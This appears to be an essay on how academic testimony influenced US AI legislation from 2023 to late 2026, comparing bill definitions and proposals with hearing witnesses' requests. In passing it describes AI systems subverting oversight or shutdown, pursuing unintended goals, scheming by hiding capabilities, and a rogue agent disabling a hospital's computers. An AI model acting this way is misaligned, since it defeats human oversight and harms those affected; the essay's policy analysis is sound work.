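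The senators' own accounts give the professors little credit. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review 09/01/2023—09/08/2023* (2023), from Blumenthal's office, linked the framework to hearings with "industry and academic leaders", but it named only Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had not yet testified. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, opened its account of the July hearing with Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Blumenthal's office, put election security first. Press releases reflect what an office thinks voters want to hear, so they may understate what the senators learned about loss of control.

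Blumenthal did connect the hearings with legislation in general. On 12 September he called them "a means to that end" and said he hoped to present a bill by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Congress never enacted the framework, but it later banned one of the harms on the list, publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, through the separate TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. Ted Cruz, who sponsored that law with Amy Klobuchar, publicly credited a Texas teenager who had been a victim.

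### One definition, part by part

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would set up a Department of Energy programme to test the most powerful models and estimate how likely each one was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines in six parts.

| Part of the definition | Closest earlier source in a hearing | Strength of the match |
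|---|---|---|
| "a loss-of-control scenario" | Russell and Bengio, July 2023 | Close |
| "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, terrorists or another enemy of the US government | Matheny, March 2023; Amodei and Bengio, July 2023 | Partial, since they also worried about individuals with no such ties |
| "a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure" | Blumenthal, July 2023, who imagined AI contaminating Washington's water | Close, but a senator supplied the example |
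| "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" | Ferguson and Whittaker, 2019; Acemoglu, November 2023 | Loose |
| "scheming behavior" | Russell on deception, July 2023 | Close in idea, but the wording has another source |
| An attempt at any of these | None | Ordinary legal drafting |

The bill lists seven behaviours, any one of which counts as loss of control. Two are very close to what the professors feared: a system "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", or it pursues goals its designers did not intend. Others are much broader. One is acting contrary to instructions, which would cover a chatbot that gave medical advice after its developer had told it not to.

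Bengio's testimony offers some support for the broad reading, because he described misalignment, the failure of AI to do what its designers intend, as already happening. One of his examples was a computer vision system that was much worse at recognising Black people's faces. On that view, biased software and a rogue superhuman machine are small and large cases of the same failure. But if every such failure counts as loss of control, the few reports that hint at a catastrophe could be overlooked among thousands of reports of ordinary errors.

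The bill defines scheming as deceiving designers or operators, including by "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". The summary of *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a December 2024 paper from Marius Hobbhahn's nonprofit, Apollo Research, uses the same term and almost exactly the same phrase. The paper is a likelier source than Hobbhahn's Senate testimony, which gave nearly the same definition but came in September 2026, a year after the bill. The closest match to the bill's wording is therefore this paper rather than any academic's testimony.

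The term "adverse incident" had also appeared before, in the senators' own 2023 framework and in the *PREPARED for AI Act*, an earlier bill about the government's use of AI. That bill defined it as an incident or malfunction that led, directly or indirectly, to any of a list of harms. The bill's sponsor, Gary Peters, had chaired the March 2023 hearing where Venkatasubramanian testified, and both Hawley and Blumenthal sat on his committee.

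The clause on civil liberties, competition and labour markets has the weakest connection to academic testimony. Witnesses had told Congress about all three, but so had Hawley. At the July 2023 hearing he named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, and attacked corporate control of AI. Because the clause joins its subjects with "and", a company could argue that an incident counts only if it erodes all three, though the sponsors probably didn't mean that.

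Even on a generous reading, the clause would do little about the harms Buolamwini described. A court might not consider one wrongful arrest a significant erosion of civil liberties, and the bill does not contain the words "bias" or "discrimination". The testing programme covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, and software that matches faces or screens job applicants usually needs far less. The Department of Energy would therefore test a handful of giant models for threats to civil liberties, but not most of the products that witnesses had complained about since 2019.

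The drafters could have copied the bill's computing-power threshold from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had used the same number and the same wording, "integer or floating-point operations". Bengio had suggested using computing power to decide which models to regulate. He could have influenced the order, which would make his effect on the bill indirect.

The bill also requires much less of developers than the professors wanted. A company that releases a covered model without joining the programme would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. To comply, it would only have to take part and hand over what the department requests, which may include the model and its training data. It would not have to prove that the model is safe or pass any test, so it could legally sell a model that had done badly in all of them. The department would have 360 days from the bill's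 enactment to recommend permanent rules, possibly including licences, and Congress would then face the harder choice of whether to adopt them.

People described the bill differently depending on what worried them. Senator Hawley's office presented it as a way of tracking dangers to Americans' national security, civil liberties and labour protections. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called it an exciting step towards preventing catastrophic and existential risks. The bill supports both descriptions because it requires the department to report on threats to civil liberties and on existential risks to humanity, though its testing programme fits MIRI's description better.

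### The proposals of late 2026

None of the following proposals was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Concern it mostly serves | Closest request from a witness or adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's liability bill | Makes developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment | Both | Ohm, in part |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Prohibits superintelligence | Catastrophic risk | No close match at the principal hearings |
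| FRONTIER Act, revised | Creates a federal regulator and evaluations, without binding safety standards | Catastrophic risk | Many witnesses who wanted outside testing |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Catastrophic risk | Marcus, Russell and Bengio |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, adds liability and allows limits on the growth of capabilities | Catastrophic risk, with some help for victims | Hobbhahn, Ohm and Kokotajlo |

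Roll Call reported that Hawley announced his liability bill the day before Paul Ohm testified, so Ohm's spoken testimony cannot have inspired it. The bill also requires recklessness, whereas Ohm asked for strict liability. Recklessness normally means that a company knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A hospital that lost its computers to a stray AI agent might therefore win under Ohm's rule but lose under Hawley's. They were closer on hacking, where both saw gaps in the criminal law. Hawley wanted to make clear that the penalties applied to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

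Hawley's interest in liability also came from outside academia. In September 2025, about two weeks after three parents told his subcommittee how chatbots had harmed their children, he joined Dick Durbin in introducing the AI LEAD Act. Hawley's office said the bill would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a defective chatbot as they can over a toy that injures a child.

The proposed ban on superintelligence is the only proposal that deals solely with catastrophe. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Witnesses at the July 2023 hearing repeatedly made nuclear comparisons. Bengio quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were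 software. Russell said a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets could not escape liability by printing a warning on it. But people compare AI to nuclear weapons so often that the similar penalty is weak evidence that legislators drew on this testimony.

Academics may well have shaped this bill, but probably not by testifying. The more likely influences are Sanders's private briefing with Hinton and Max Tegmark, a week before he proposed the ban, and a public statement of October 2025 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed the statement.

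The FRONTIER Act began as a draft with broader aims, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. In their Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they named national security, accountability, jobs and privacy as the urgent questions. Roll Call reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, instead praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, though he opposed its plan to override state laws.

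In July the two members turned one part of the draft into a bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* says the bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers of frontier models. The title of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting, and does not mention jobs or privacy. Witnesses of both kinds had asked for audits and transparency, but a bill limited to frontier developers mostly helps those who worry about frontier models.

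Trahan later revised the bill. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, compared her new version with the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill comes closest to the licences that academics requested in 2023.

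The SAFE AI draft has the most in common with a single hearing. It would place government evaluators inside companies, similar to the embedded evaluators Hobbhahn requested in September 2026. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which Ohm testified about, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what Kokotajlo discussed. Three matches with one panel are less likely to be a coincidence than one would be. Still, the witnesses had promoted these ideas elsewhere, and drafting may have started before they spoke. Of the three, only Ohm was an academic. A statement from the sponsors, or dated drafts from before and after 30 September, would be much better evidence of the hearing's influence.

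These three proposals regulate the most advanced models, so they would do little for someone wrongly denied a flat or a job by screening software. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would do more because it covers companies that use automated systems for such decisions, even if the software is simple.
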